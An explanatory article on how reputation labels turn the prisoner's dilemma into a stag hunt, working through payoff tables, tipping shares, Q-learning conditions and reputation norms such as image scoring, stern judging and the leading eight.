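# How Reputation Turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, and Whether Learning Agents Reach the Efficient Equilibrium

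## What are the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and a reputation system?

Indirect reciprocity sustains cooperation among people who may never meet again. Someone who helps a stranger earns a good reputation, which makes others who learn of it more likely to help her later, while someone who refuses earns a bad reputation and gets less help. Researchers study this process with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose payoffs depend on what others choose, and more recently with software agents that learn by trial and error. They rely mainly on two small games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always does better by defecting than by cooperating. In the stag hunt, a player does better by cooperating, provided the other player cooperates too.

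### The donation game

The version of the prisoner's dilemma that most reputation research uses is the donation game. Each of two players either cooperates, which costs her an amount c and gives her partner a benefit b, or defects, which costs nothing and gives nothing. Both amounts are positive and b is larger than c. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, simulate a reputation system with b = 5 and c = 1. With those values a player's own payoffs are:

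| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 4 | −1 |
| Player defects | 5 | 0 |

If the partner cooperates, a player earns 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If the partner defects, she earns 0 by defecting and loses 1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by exactly the cost c = 1 in both cases, because her choice doesn't affect whether she receives the partner's gift, only whether she gives one herself. Defecting is therefore a dominant action, meaning that it is best whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, each earns 0 instead of the 4 they would have earned by both cooperating.

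Game theorists also use standard letters for the four payoffs: R (reward) for mutual cooperation, S (sucker's payoff) for cooperating alone, T (temptation) for defecting alone, and P (punishment) for mutual defection. Here R = b − c = 4, S = −c = −1, T = b = 5 and P = 0. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

A Nash equilibrium, or just an equilibrium, is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing her own choice alone. The only equilibrium in the donation game is mutual defection. If both players cooperate, either can gain 1 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, she can gain 1 by defecting too.

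### The stag hunt

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* about hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, and any of whom may run off after a passing hare. Geng and colleagues use a version with (R, S, T, P) = (4, 0, 2, 1):

| | Partner cooperates (stag) | Partner defects (hare) |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates (stag) | 4 | 0 |
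| Player defects (hare) | 2 | 1 |

The important change is that R now exceeds T. If your partner hunts stag, you earn 4 by hunting stag and 2 by hunting hare. If your partner hunts hare, you earn nothing by hunting stag and 1 by hunting hare. The best choice therefore depends on your partner's, and the game has two pure equilibria, meaning ones in which each player picks a single action instead of randomising. Either both players cooperate or both defect. A mismatched pair is unstable because either player would gain by switching. The stag hunter's payoff would rise from 0 to 1, and the hare hunter's from 2 to 4.

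Each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for everyone than any other equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is payoff-dominant in every stag hunt.

In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action earns more on average when a player has no idea what her partner will do and treats both actions as equally likely. In this stag hunt, cooperating earns 4 or 0, an average of 2, and defecting earns 2 or 1, an average of 1.5. Cooperation is risk-dominant when R + S > T + P, and here 4 is greater than 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant.

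That depends on the payoffs. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Skyrms (2001) sets the value of a hare at 3 whatever the partner does and keeps the stag payoffs at 4 with the partner's help and 0 without it, which makes hare hunting risk-dominant. In *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, Gold and Colman (2018) discuss a harsher version by the game theorist Robert Aumann, with payoffs of 9, 0, 8 and 7. We can compare all three games by how likely the partner must be to cooperate before cooperating earns more on average. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns pR + (1 − p)S on average and defecting earns pT + (1 − p)P. The two are equal at p = (P − S) / (R − T + P − S).

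| Payoffs (R, S, T, P) | Average from cooperating, partner 50/50 | Average from defecting, partner 50/50 | Cooperate if partner's likelihood of cooperating exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 2, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| 4, 0, 3, 3 | 2 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 9, 0, 8, 7 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 7/8 |

Which equilibrium is risk dominant depends on whether the last column is below or above one half, not on the worst possible outcome. Skyrms distinguishes the cautious player, who treats the partner's actions as equally likely, from the pessimist, who always expects the worst. The pessimist hunts hare in all three games because the lowest payoff from hunting stag is always zero.

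Standard game theory does not show that rational players will settle on the equilibrium that is better for both. As Gold and Colman explain, a player has reason to cooperate only if she expects her partner to, and her partner is in the same position, so the reasoning is circular. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who defined the two kinds of dominance, proposed adding a principle that rational players choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Harsanyi later gave it up, persuaded by an argument of Aumann's about talk. In a game like Aumann's, a player who intends to hunt hare still wants her partner to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would therefore urge him to hunt stag whatever she planned to do herself, so he learns nothing from her promise to hunt stag too. The argument has less force in Skyrms's version, where a hare hunter gets 3 regardless and has no motive to mislead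 anyone. It does apply to the payoffs of 4, 0, 2 and 1, because there a hare hunter gets 2 if her partner hunts stag and only 1 if he doesn't.

### One round of a reputation system

When the same two people keep meeting, they don't need reputations, because each can remember how the other behaved and respond in kind. This is called direct reciprocity, and the best-known example is tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. Skyrms works through a case in which two players have a 0.6 chance of playing again after each round, and each either always defects or cooperates until the other defects. The repeated prisoner's dilemma then has the payoffs of a stag hunt.

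This breaks down among strangers, since you are unlikely to want help tomorrow from the person you refused today. Indirect reciprocity lets other people do the rewarding and refusing instead. It also needs a record of past behaviour, a way for newcomers to read it, and a rule for writing it. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) argue in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* that such a system turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. They use a simple design, in which one round goes as follows.

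1. The system pairs the agents at random, and draws new pairs every round.
2. Each agent reads its partner's reputation label, which is either 1 or 0. Researchers usually say "good" and "bad", but nothing in the design gives the digits that meaning. Agents could just as well treat 0 as the mark of a worthy partner.
3. Each agent cooperates or defects according to its action rule, and both collect their payoffs from the donation game. A rule that can depend on both agents' labels has to cover four combinations with one of two actions each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. One of them is the discriminator, which cooperates with partners labelled 1 and defects against partners labelled 0, whatever its own label.
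4. An observer judges both agents by a social norm. The norm takes an agent's action, and often the labels of those involved, and returns a new label for that agent.
5. The new labels replace the old ones. Occasionally an error flips a label; Anastassacos and colleagues set the chance at one in a thousand. Over a long run these errors wash out the influence of whatever labels the agents started with.

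Suppose agent A has a reputation of 1, agent B has a reputation of 0, and both are discriminators. A defects because B's reputation is bad, while B cooperates because A's is good. With b = 5 and c = 1, A earns 5 and B loses 1. The observer then judges both agents. A norm meant to encourage help would give B a 1 for helping a good partner. A gets a 0 for defecting if the norm is based only on actions, but keeps its 1 if the norm allows agents to refuse bad partners. A's new reputation determines whether it can expect help in the next round.

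*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) sorts norms by the information they use. First-order norms use only the action. Second-order norms also use the partner's label, and third-order norms add the actor's own previous label. Unlike in the five steps above, each round of the paper's model has one donor and one recipient, and only the donor acts and gets a new label. This difference matters less than it might seem, because the donation game consists of two separate gifts, one in each direction.

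Models also differ in how reliably agents know each other's labels. Glynatsi and colleagues assume that everyone knows and agrees on everyone's label. In Geng and colleagues' model, an agent learns its partner's label only with probability q, and otherwise treats the partner as good. They set q to 0.9 in their simulation, so a bad agent still gets help from about one discriminator in ten.

### Copying others and learning from one's own rewards

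Finding a game's equilibria doesn't explain how agents reach one. Researchers have two main accounts of how agents adapt, which differ in what an agent must know.

The older account is imitation. In evolutionary game theory, which the biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the 1970s, agents compare how well they are doing and copy those who do better, so that successful strategies spread through a population much as successful genes do. For a large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the replicator equation describes the process:

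$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f})$$

Here x_i is the share of the population using strategy i, f_i is the average payoff of that strategy, and f̄ is the average payoff across the population. A strategy's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less.

Imitation describes some human behaviour fairly well, though probably not most of its detail. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports experimental evidence that imitation accounts for about 62% of strategic choices. It also cites experiments in which people often went by what others did and not by what others earned, which fits poorly with models that assume people copy high earners. To copy success, a software agent has to know the other agents' strategies and earnings, and an agent working on its own may know neither.

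Reinforcement learning is the alternative. The agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts, without looking at anyone else's results. A common method is Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-learning*, set out in its standard form. The agent keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After every step it revises one entry:

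$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here r is the reward the agent has just received and s′ is the situation it faces next. The "max" term is the agent's current estimate of the value of the best action a′ in that situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much that value counts relative to r. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the agent moves its old estimate towards the new evidence.

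For example, suppose an agent meets a partner labelled good, and its estimate for cooperating in that situation is 10. It cooperates and earns 4. The next partner is also labelled good, so the agent's highest estimate for any action is again 10. With γ = 0.9, this experience gives a value of 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, which is 3 more than the old estimate. With α = 0.1, the agent raises its estimate by a tenth of that difference, to 10.3.

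Most of the time the agent picks the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it picks at random to keep testing the alternatives. In the experiments of Anastassacos and colleagues, ε is 0.1 and there are only two actions, so an agent takes the one it rates lower about once in twenty rounds. The designer decides what counts as a situation. The learners of Anastassacos and colleagues see only the partner's label, so the table has four entries, while those of Geng and colleagues can take both agents' labels into account.

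The two accounts are mathematically related. Geng and colleagues show that some forms of reinforcement learning follow an equation very like the replicator equation, except that it describes changes in the probabilities with which a single agent picks its actions, not changes in shares of a population. But an imitator can copy a successful neighbour's complete action rule at once, including responses the imitator has never tried, whereas a Q-learner has to build its rule one entry at a time from the consequences of its own actions, while the other agents are changing their behaviour too.

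In a donation game without labels, defecting remains the better action for a Q-learner. The agent has only one situation to observe, so s′ is the same whatever it does, and the future term adds the same amount to both actions. The actions therefore differ only in their payoff within the round, where cooperating yields c less than defecting (1 in the example), and raising γ doesn't change this. Even so, Geng and colleagues show that two Q-learners that start with optimistic enough estimates can settle where they value the two actions equally, and cooperate more often than they defect. This happens only if ε is below 1 − √(c/b), or about 0.55 with b = 5 and c = 1, and they attribute it to biased estimates that too little exploration leaves uncorrected. Labels can give an agent a real reason to cooperate, because its action in one round can then affect how its partners treat it in the next.

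## How does a reputation label change the payoffs?

A good label benefits an agent only if other agents act on it, and the size of the benefit depends on how often they can read it. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) includes both conditions in a payoff table for the donation game. The population consists of defectors, who never help, and discriminators, who help unless they know that their partner is a defector. An agent knows its partner's reputation with probability q.

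### Discriminators and defectors

Two discriminators always help each other because neither has a bad reputation. Each earns b − c, the same as two cooperators earn without labels.

When a discriminator meets a defector, it recognises the defector with probability q and refuses to cooperate. Otherwise it cooperates, loses c and gets nothing back, so its average payoff is −c(1 − q). The defector gains b only when it isn't recognised, so its average payoff is b(1 − q). Two defectors earn nothing from each other.

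| | Partner is a discriminator | Partner is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | b − c | −c(1 − q) |
| Defector | b(1 − q) | 0 |

With q = 0 nobody can read a label, and the table is the ordinary donation game. Now take b = 5 and c = 1 as before, and let agents know their partner's reputation half the time:

| | Partner is a discriminator | Partner is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 4 | −0.5 |
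| Defector | 2.5 | 0 |

In standard notation, the payoffs are (R, S, T, P) = (4, −0.5, 2.5, 0). This is a stag hunt because R exceeds T and P exceeds S. Among discriminators, an agent earns 4 by discriminating and 2.5 by defecting. Among defectors, it earns 0 by defecting and loses 0.5 per meeting by discriminating.

Without labels, a player gains c by defecting against either kind of partner. With labels, the gain is b(1 − q) − (b − c) = c − bq against a discriminator and c(1 − q) against a defector. Both gains shrink as q rises, but the gain against a discriminator shrinks faster, because a recognised defector loses the benefit b, while a discriminator who recognises a defector saves only the cost c. The gain from defecting therefore reaches zero at q = c/b against a discriminator, but only at q = 1 against a defector.

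If q is below c/b (0.2 in the example), defecting is better against everyone, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If q is between c/b and 1, discriminating is the best reply to discriminators and defecting is the best reply to defectors. Each strategy is then evolutionarily stable against the other, meaning that once nearly everyone uses it, a few agents using the other strategy earn less.

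When q = 1, a discriminator recognises every defector and gives it nothing, so the discriminator earns 0 from that meeting, the same as defectors earn from each other. Defectors then have no advantage even when almost everyone defects, and discriminators gain whenever they meet each other. Cooney (2020), in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation in a Model of Multilevel Selection*, places this case on the boundary between the stag hunt and a game in which cooperating is better whatever the partner does. Any chance of failing to recognise a defector, however small, makes the game a stag hunt again.

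### The tipping share

How many discriminators does it take before discriminating pays? Suppose they make up a share x of a large population that pairs at random. A discriminator then earns on average

$$x(b-c) - (1-x)\,c(1-q)$$

and a defector earns

$$x\,b(1-q).$$

Setting the two equal and solving for x gives the tipping share:

$$x^* = \frac{c(1-q)}{q(b-c)}$$

With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.5, the tipping share is 0.5 / (0.5 × 4), or 25%. At that share, a discriminator earns 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, and a defector also earns 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625. If successful strategies spread by imitation, a population with more than 25% discriminators moves towards having only discriminators, and one with fewer moves towards having only defectors. The tipping share therefore separates two basins of attraction, which are the sets of starting points from which a population moves to each equilibrium.

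The same tipping share can be derived more intuitively. Compared with a defector, a discriminator gets extra help when its partner is also a discriminator and would have recognised a defector. This happens in a fraction xq of meetings, so the extra help is worth xqb. The discriminator also bears the cost c in every meeting except the fraction q(1 − x) in which it recognises a defector. At the tipping share, the extra help equals the total cost, and both are 0.625 in the example.

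| q | Payoffs (R, S, T, P) | Game | Tipping share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, −1, 5, 0 | prisoner's dilemma | none |
| 0.2 | 4, −0.8, 4, 0 | borderline | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4, −0.7, 3.5, 0 | stag hunt | 58% |
| 0.5 | 4, −0.5, 2.5, 0 | stag hunt | 25% |
| 0.9 | 4, −0.1, 0.5, 0 | stag hunt | 2.8% |
| 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | borderline | 0% |

The second equilibrium is fragile when q is only just above c/b. Discriminators then persist only if they make up nearly the whole population, so a small group of defectors can tip it into defection. As q rises, the tipping share, which is the share of discriminators needed to sustain cooperation, falls from 100% towards zero. Raising b relative to c also lowers it. For example, at q = 0.5, doubling b from 5 to 10 lowers the tipping share from 25% to 11%.

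Nowak draws two stricter thresholds from the same table. Discriminating is risk-dominant when the tipping share is below one half, which requires q to exceed 2c/(b + c), or one third in the example. He calls a strategy advantageous if a single agent using it, in a finite population of agents using the other strategy, is more likely to eventually take over than a newcomer with the same payoff as the rest. When payoffs have only a weak effect on which strategies spread, discriminating is advantageous if the tipping share is below one third, which requires q to exceed 3c/(b + 2c), or about 0.43 in the example. Universal defection remains an equilibrium even when q exceeds both thresholds, but they help predict which equilibrium a population is likely to reach.

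Labels can also lower the total payoff. When a discriminator refuses to help a defector, it saves 1 and the defector goes without 5, so the total falls by 4. Cooney gives a formula for the average payoff in a mixed population, which for the donation game is (b − c)x[1 − q(1 − x)]. With a quarter of discriminators and q = 0.5, the average is 0.625 per agent. If the same quarter helped everybody, it would be 1. If labels don't change how many agents help, a population that stays mixed is worse off with them. Labels are beneficial only when they change which strategy spreads.

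### An agent that looks ahead

Nowak's table compares complete strategies, which suits agents that imitate one another. A Q-learner instead compares single actions, and Geng and colleagues derive the condition under which helping does better for such an agent.

The norm is image scoring, under which helping always earns a good label and refusing always earns a bad one. Everyone except the learner has a good label and is a discriminator, meaning they help partners with good labels and refuse those with bad ones. The learner always refuses bad partners, so it only has to learn whether to help good ones.

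With b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.5 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the learner earns 4 per round if it helps now and in every later round. A reward n rounds ahead is multiplied by 0.9ⁿ, so the discounted total is 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40.

Suppose instead that the agent refuses once, then resumes helping. It earns 5 in this round. In the next round it carries a bad label, which its partner sees half the time, so it receives 2.5 on average and loses 1 by helping, for a net 1.5. That help restores its good label, and it earns 4 a round from then on. The total is 5 + 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.81 × 40 = 38.75, which is 1.25 less than the 40 it would earn by always helping.

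In general, refusing saves c today and loses b tomorrow with probability q, and tomorrow counts for only γ as much as today. Helping a good partner therefore beats refusing by

$$\gamma q b - c$$

which is positive when

$$\gamma q > \frac{c}{b}.$$

The gap is the same for a learner that starts the round with a bad label, because its action this round doesn't affect whether its current partner refuses it because of that label.

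Only the product of γ and q matters, so halving γ has the same effect as halving the share of partners who can read the label. In the example with q = 0.5, γ must exceed 0.4. If q is 0.2 or less, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. As γ approaches 1, the condition becomes Nowak's, q > c/b. His table includes no delay because each strategy meets partners who already know, or don't know, what kind of agent it is.

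If every other agent defects regardless of labels, the learner receives 0 from them in every round, whatever it does. The gap between helping and refusing is therefore −c, whatever the values of γ and q. The norm doesn't affect the gap either, because it only determines who gets which label, and the other agents don't act on labels. The same holds if they sometimes help by accident while exploring, provided they do so regardless of the learner's label. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium for learners at every discount factor and under every norm, even when everyone can read every label.

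The learner's gap is the payoff an agent loses by helping when nobody will return the help, which is always c. This is consistent with Nowak's table, where defectors lose their advantage at q = 1 only because a discriminator surrounded by defectors recognises them all and so never helps.

If a share x of the other agents are discriminators and the rest ignore labels, a good label in the next round is worth xqb on average, and under image scoring the gap becomes γxqb − c. The gap rises linearly from −c at x = 0 to γqb − c at x = 1, which are the two results for learners. With the numbers above, it is zero at x = 0.44. A learner with perfectly accurate estimates would stop helping below that share and help above it.

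### Where the stag-hunt description comes from

The idea that a prisoner's dilemma can really be a stag hunt is older than the research on labels. Skyrms finds it in *Leviathan*, in Hobbes's reply to "the Foole", a character who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he gains by it. Hobbes argues that someone known to break agreements can find a place in society only through other people's error. This is an argument about reputation, since the people who shut the offender out need not be the ones he wronged. In Nowak's table, the probability of their error is 1 − q, the chance of failing to recognise a defector.

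The model that Skyrms builds from it, however, is his repeated game between two players, with a 0.6 chance of another round. In one round, mutual cooperation pays each of them 3, mutual defection pays 2, a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 1. With Trigger as the name for cooperating until the other defects, the expected totals are:

| | Partner uses Trigger | Partner uses Always Defect |
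|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 7.5 | 4 |
| Always Defect | 7 | 5 |

If the chance of another round were below 0.5, the repeated game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Even when the chance is high enough, Skyrms writes, repetition "has not solved the problem of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" but has turned it into the problem of cooperation in the stag hunt, where a player who can't count on the other still has reason to play safe.

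The result carries over exactly to reputations. Nowak points out that his payoff table for labels is the same, up to a constant factor, as the table for two players who meet again with probability w, once w replaces q. A defector who keeps meeting the same partner can exploit that partner only in the first round, a fraction 1 − w of the expected rounds, just as a defector who meets strangers can exploit only the fraction 1 − q who don't know its reputation.

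Skyrms's numbers show the match. His players can expect 2.5 rounds, and dividing his four totals by 2.5 gives 3, 1.6, 2.8 and 2. Those are also the payoffs in his one-round game if the players are strangers who know each other's reputations with probability 0.6. The calculation for strangers follows Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, who extend the table from the donation game to every prisoner's dilemma. They find that cooperation becomes stable when

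$$q > \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

and that defection is always stable, because P exceeds S. For the donation game the right-hand side is c/b. For Skyrms's game it is (4 − 3) / (4 − 2) = 0.5, which is the figure he gives for repetition.

The condition on q had appeared earlier, in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998), which Nowak wrote with Karl Sigmund. No one described the result as a stag hunt until some time later. Taylor and Nowak call it a coordination game, the broader class of games in which each of two strategies is the best reply to itself. In *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’* (2020), Hiromu Ito and Jun Tanimoto concluded that reputation, like repetition, turns some prisoner's dilemmas into stag hunts. In 2018 they had compared several mechanisms for cooperation and mistakenly reported that repetition has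 this effect but reputation doesn't. When they recalculated the payoffs, they found that the tables for the two mechanisms were identical.

Players in a prisoner's dilemma have two reasons to defect: the temptation to exploit a cooperator (T above R) and the danger of being exploited by a defector (P above S). Repetition and reputation can remove the temptation but not the danger, so the result is a stag hunt rather than a game in which cooperating is always best.

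Anastassacos and colleagues then brought the description to reinforcement learning. They call the game "stag-hunt-like" because defection remains an equilibrium even when a good norm is in force. This wording is safer than "stag hunt" because a game with sixteen possible action rules, instead of two strategies, may have more than two equilibria. The online essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* raises a related difficulty. It argues that most real prisoner's dilemmas are repeated, so players can react to the past and consider later payoffs, but that such games have many equilibria and different players may prefer different ones. In a two-strategy stag hunt, all players agree on which equilibrium is better.

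### What the two-strategy table assumes

Nowak describes the condition on q as necessary for cooperation to evolve through reputation. It isn't sufficient, and the table describes a working reputation system only if several assumptions hold.

In this model, a discriminator may fail to recognise a defector but never mistakes another discriminator for one. If discriminators wrongly refused each other one time in ten, each would earn 3.6 from the other instead of 4, and q would have to exceed 0.28 instead of 0.2, even if the wrongful refusals didn't damage anyone's label. Nowak also noted that no one had yet exactly analysed the more realistic case in which reputations come in degrees and people hold different opinions of the same person.

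All the risk in the game comes from the fact that discriminators also trust strangers. If they helped only partners they knew to be good, a defector could never exploti them. The four payoffs would be q(b − c), 0, 0 and 0, and discriminating would never do worse than defecting. But two discriminators would then help each other only when they knew each other's reputations, and a newcomer with no record would get no help.

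The table also leaves out agents that help everyone. In a population without defectors they earn b − c, the same as discriminators, so their numbers can drift upwards. But defectors can exploit them. If discriminators make up a share y of the helpful agents, a rare defector earns b(1 − yq), which is more than the helpful agents earn once y falls below c/(qb). With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.5, this threshold is 40%. A similar problem arises in repeated games, where Nowak reports that populations often cycle between defectors, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators.

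The most important assumption is that refusing to help a defector doesn't harm a discriminator's own reputation. The table requires this because it has discriminators always helping each other, even though they refuse defectors. The assumption is plausible if a label reflects what kind of agent someone is, but it is false under image scoring, where the label reflects only the last action and a justified refusal looks the same as a selfish one.

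We can work out how much this changes the tipping share. Let g be the fraction of discriminators that have a good label. Under image scoring this is the fraction that helped in the last round. Defectors all have bad labels, so the fraction of the whole population with a good label is xg. A discriminator helps unless it sees a bad label, which gives g = 1 − q(1 − xg), or

$$g = \frac{1-q}{1-qx}.$$

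When q = 0.5 and discriminators make up a quarter of the population, g is only 0.57. About 43% of discriminators therefore have a bad label at any moment, although none has refused to help anyone it believed to be good. A discriminator now gains xqb over a defector only when its own label is good, and it loses c only when it helps. Both happen with probability g, so its advantage is g(xqb − c). This is positive when x exceeds c/(qb), so the tipping share is 40%, compared with 25% in Nowak's table.

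The threshold for stability against defectors is still q above c/b. But image scoring has a second weakness. Any act of help earns a good label, so helping a bad partner is worth γqb − c to a learner, the same as helping a good one. If everyone helped both, defectors would lose nothing by defecting. Geng and colleagues avoid this problem in their derivation by not allowing agents to help bad partners.

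Theoretical work reviewed in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* found that image scoring also can't keep cooperation stable once agents sometimes fail to give help they meant to give. Other norms excuse an agent for refusing to help a bad partner. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) defines one such norm, under which refusing a bad partner earns a good label and helping one earns a bad label. For eight norms that excuse a good agent's refusal to help a bad one, Geng and colleagues find that cooperation is stable when γ exceeds c/b, provided agents can nearly always read each other's labels. This is the same condition as before with q close to 1, but here the learners are free to help bad partners and have no reason to.

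## Which rules for assigning reputations make cooperation stable, and how many equilibria do they create?

With two labels and two actions, there are few enough norms for researchers to list and check them all. A norm based on an agent's action and its partner's label assigns the agent a 1 or a 0 in each of four cases, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such norms. Anastassacos and colleagues number them by writing the four results in a fixed order and reading the digits as a binary number. Stern judging, for example, is 1001, or norm 9. Smit and Santos, in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, tabulate four of the following five norms in the same way. The fifth, norm 0, gives everyone a bad label whatever they do.

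| Norm | Number | New label for refusing a 0 | Refusing a 1 | Helping a 0 | Helping a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone bad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shunning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Image scoring | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stern judging | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Simple standing | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Apart from norm 0, these norms differ only in how they judge actions towards a bad partner. Under stern judging and simple standing, an agent gets a reputation of 1 for refusing to cooperate with a bad partner, which researchers call justified defection.

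The sixteen action rules have a similar four-digit code. The digits give the agent's action (1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting) for the label pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the agent's own label first and its partner's second. Always defecting is 0000, or rule 0, and always cooperating is 1111, or rule 15. The discriminator, which cooperates only with partners labelled 1, is 0101, or rule 5. Its mirror image, which cooperates only with partners labelled 0, is 1010, or rule 10.

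The examples below keep b = 5 and c = 1 and assume that everyone can read every label (q = 1).

### Why image scoring fails

Because image scoring punishes justified refusals, a good and a bad discriminator who meet swap labels. The good one refuses and gets a 0, while the bad one helps and gets a 1. When two discriminators with the same label meet, both keep it. Only errors therefore change the number of bad labels.

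Suppose an error flips any label with the same small probability χ. The share g of good labels settles where as many labels turn bad as turn good, so χg = χ(1 − g) and g = 1/2. Rarer errors slow the decline but don't change where it ends. At Anastassacos and colleagues' error rate of one in a thousand, the share of good labels takes about 350 rounds to fall from 100% to 75%. Under stern judging or simple standing, by contrast, a discriminator earns a good label whoever it meets, so 99.9% of labels stay good.

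Once half of the labels are bad, discriminators help each other only half the time and earn 2 per round instead of 4. Under image scoring, unconditional cooperators always have good labels, so all the discriminators help them and they earn 4. Unconditional cooperators therefore become more common relative to discriminators, but they do nothing to keep defectors out.

Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, derive a general version of this result for a population of discriminators, unconditional cooperators and defectors. A discriminator's lead over a defector equals an unconditional cooperator's lead over a defector, multiplied by

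$$1 - q + qg,$$

which is the probability that a discriminator tries to help its partner. This is less than 1 whenever some labels are bad and agents can sometimes read them. So if discriminators earn more than defectors, unconditional cooperators earn more still. They spread until the share of discriminators has fallen to about c/(qb), or 20% in the example. At that share all three types earn the same, and nothing holds the population there. A small chance fall in the number of discriminators puts defectors ahead, and they take over.

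Leimar and Hammerstein criticised image scoring on theoretical grounds in 2001. In 2003, Panchanathan and Boyd showed in *A tale of two defectors* that image scoring can't support indirect reciprocity once agents make errors, whereas a standing strategy, which distinguishes justified from unjustified refusals, can. Standing requires more information, because an observer without a shared record would need to know how the partner had behaved, how the partner's own partners had behaved, and so on. Brandt and Sigmund thought that rumour could make this information easier to get, but at a greater risk of mistakes and manipulation. A public label solves most of the problem because it condenses the partner's history into one digit.

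The failure also depends on how agents meet and what they know. According to Brandt and Sigmund, Fishman found that a mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators can resist defectors if everyone plays the same fixed number of rounds. They replied that players are more likely to enter a population at different times, and that the mixture then fails whatever the number of rounds. But they also found that a stable mixture exists if agents know more people as they get older and the average level of information is high enough. In each round, a discriminator saves money by refusing help based on what it knows now, but loses help because of refusals it made when it knew less. This small advantage keeps enough discriminators in the population to make defecting unprofitable.

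*Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) instead changes how agents meet. With random pairing, image scoring produced cycles of cooperation and defection in the model. When donors could choose whom in their group to help, if anyone, cooperation was almost complete.

Anastassacos and colleagues nevertheless describe image scoring with rule 5 as a stable equilibrium. It resists defectors, but if pairing is random and errors occur even occasionally, an agent surrounded by discriminators would do better by helping everyone.

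### The leading eight

Norms can also take the actor's own previous label into account. They must then cover eight cases instead of four, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible norms. Combining these with the 16 action rules gives 4,096 pairs (Lee, Murase and Baek, 2021, *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*). Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa checked them all in 2004 and found eight that make cooperation stable, now known as the leading eight.

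Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, state the two tests that a pair has to pass. Cooperation must approach 100% as errors become rare, and when errors are rare but still occur, a few agents who switch to any other action rule must earn strictly less than everyone else. The leading eight all share these features:

| Actor's label | Partner's label | What the actor does | Label for helping | Label for refusing |
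|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | helps | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | refuses | either | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | helps | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | depends on the norm | either | either |

Three entries can be either 1 or 0, which gives 2³ = 8 norms. When both agents are bad, the actor should help only if helping earns a 1 and refusing earns a 0. Two of the eight norms meet this condition.

Under all of the leading eight rules, good agents help each other and stay good, and anyone who refuses to help a good partner becomes bad. A good agent can refuse to help a bad partner and stay good, and a bad agent becomes good again as soon as it helps a good partner. The rules differ on whether a good agent who helps a bad partner stays good, and on how to judge an agent when both it and its partner are bad. These cases matter less because bad labels are rare in a cooperative population.

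As Murase and Hilbe explain, good agents have to refuse to help bad ones because almost all help in a cooperative population comes from good agents, so a bad label would otherwise have no consequence. The leading eight rules let a good agent keep its good reputation when it refuses to help a bad one, whereas image scoring damages its reputation for any refusal.

Of the leading eight norms, only stern judging and simple standing ignore the actor's own label, so only these two are among the sixteen norms in the four-digit code.

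The apology also affects how large the benefit of cooperation has to be. If an agent refuses a good partner, it saves c. Under the leading eight, it then misses a benefit b and still has to pay c to regain its good label, so refusing is a mistake whenever b is greater than c. Murase and Hilbe found sixteen other stable norms, which they call the secondary sixteen, under which a bad agent regains its label by refusing a good partner. The offender then saves c twice but misses b, so cooperation is stable only if b is greater than 2c. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, only the leading eight would keep cooperation stable.

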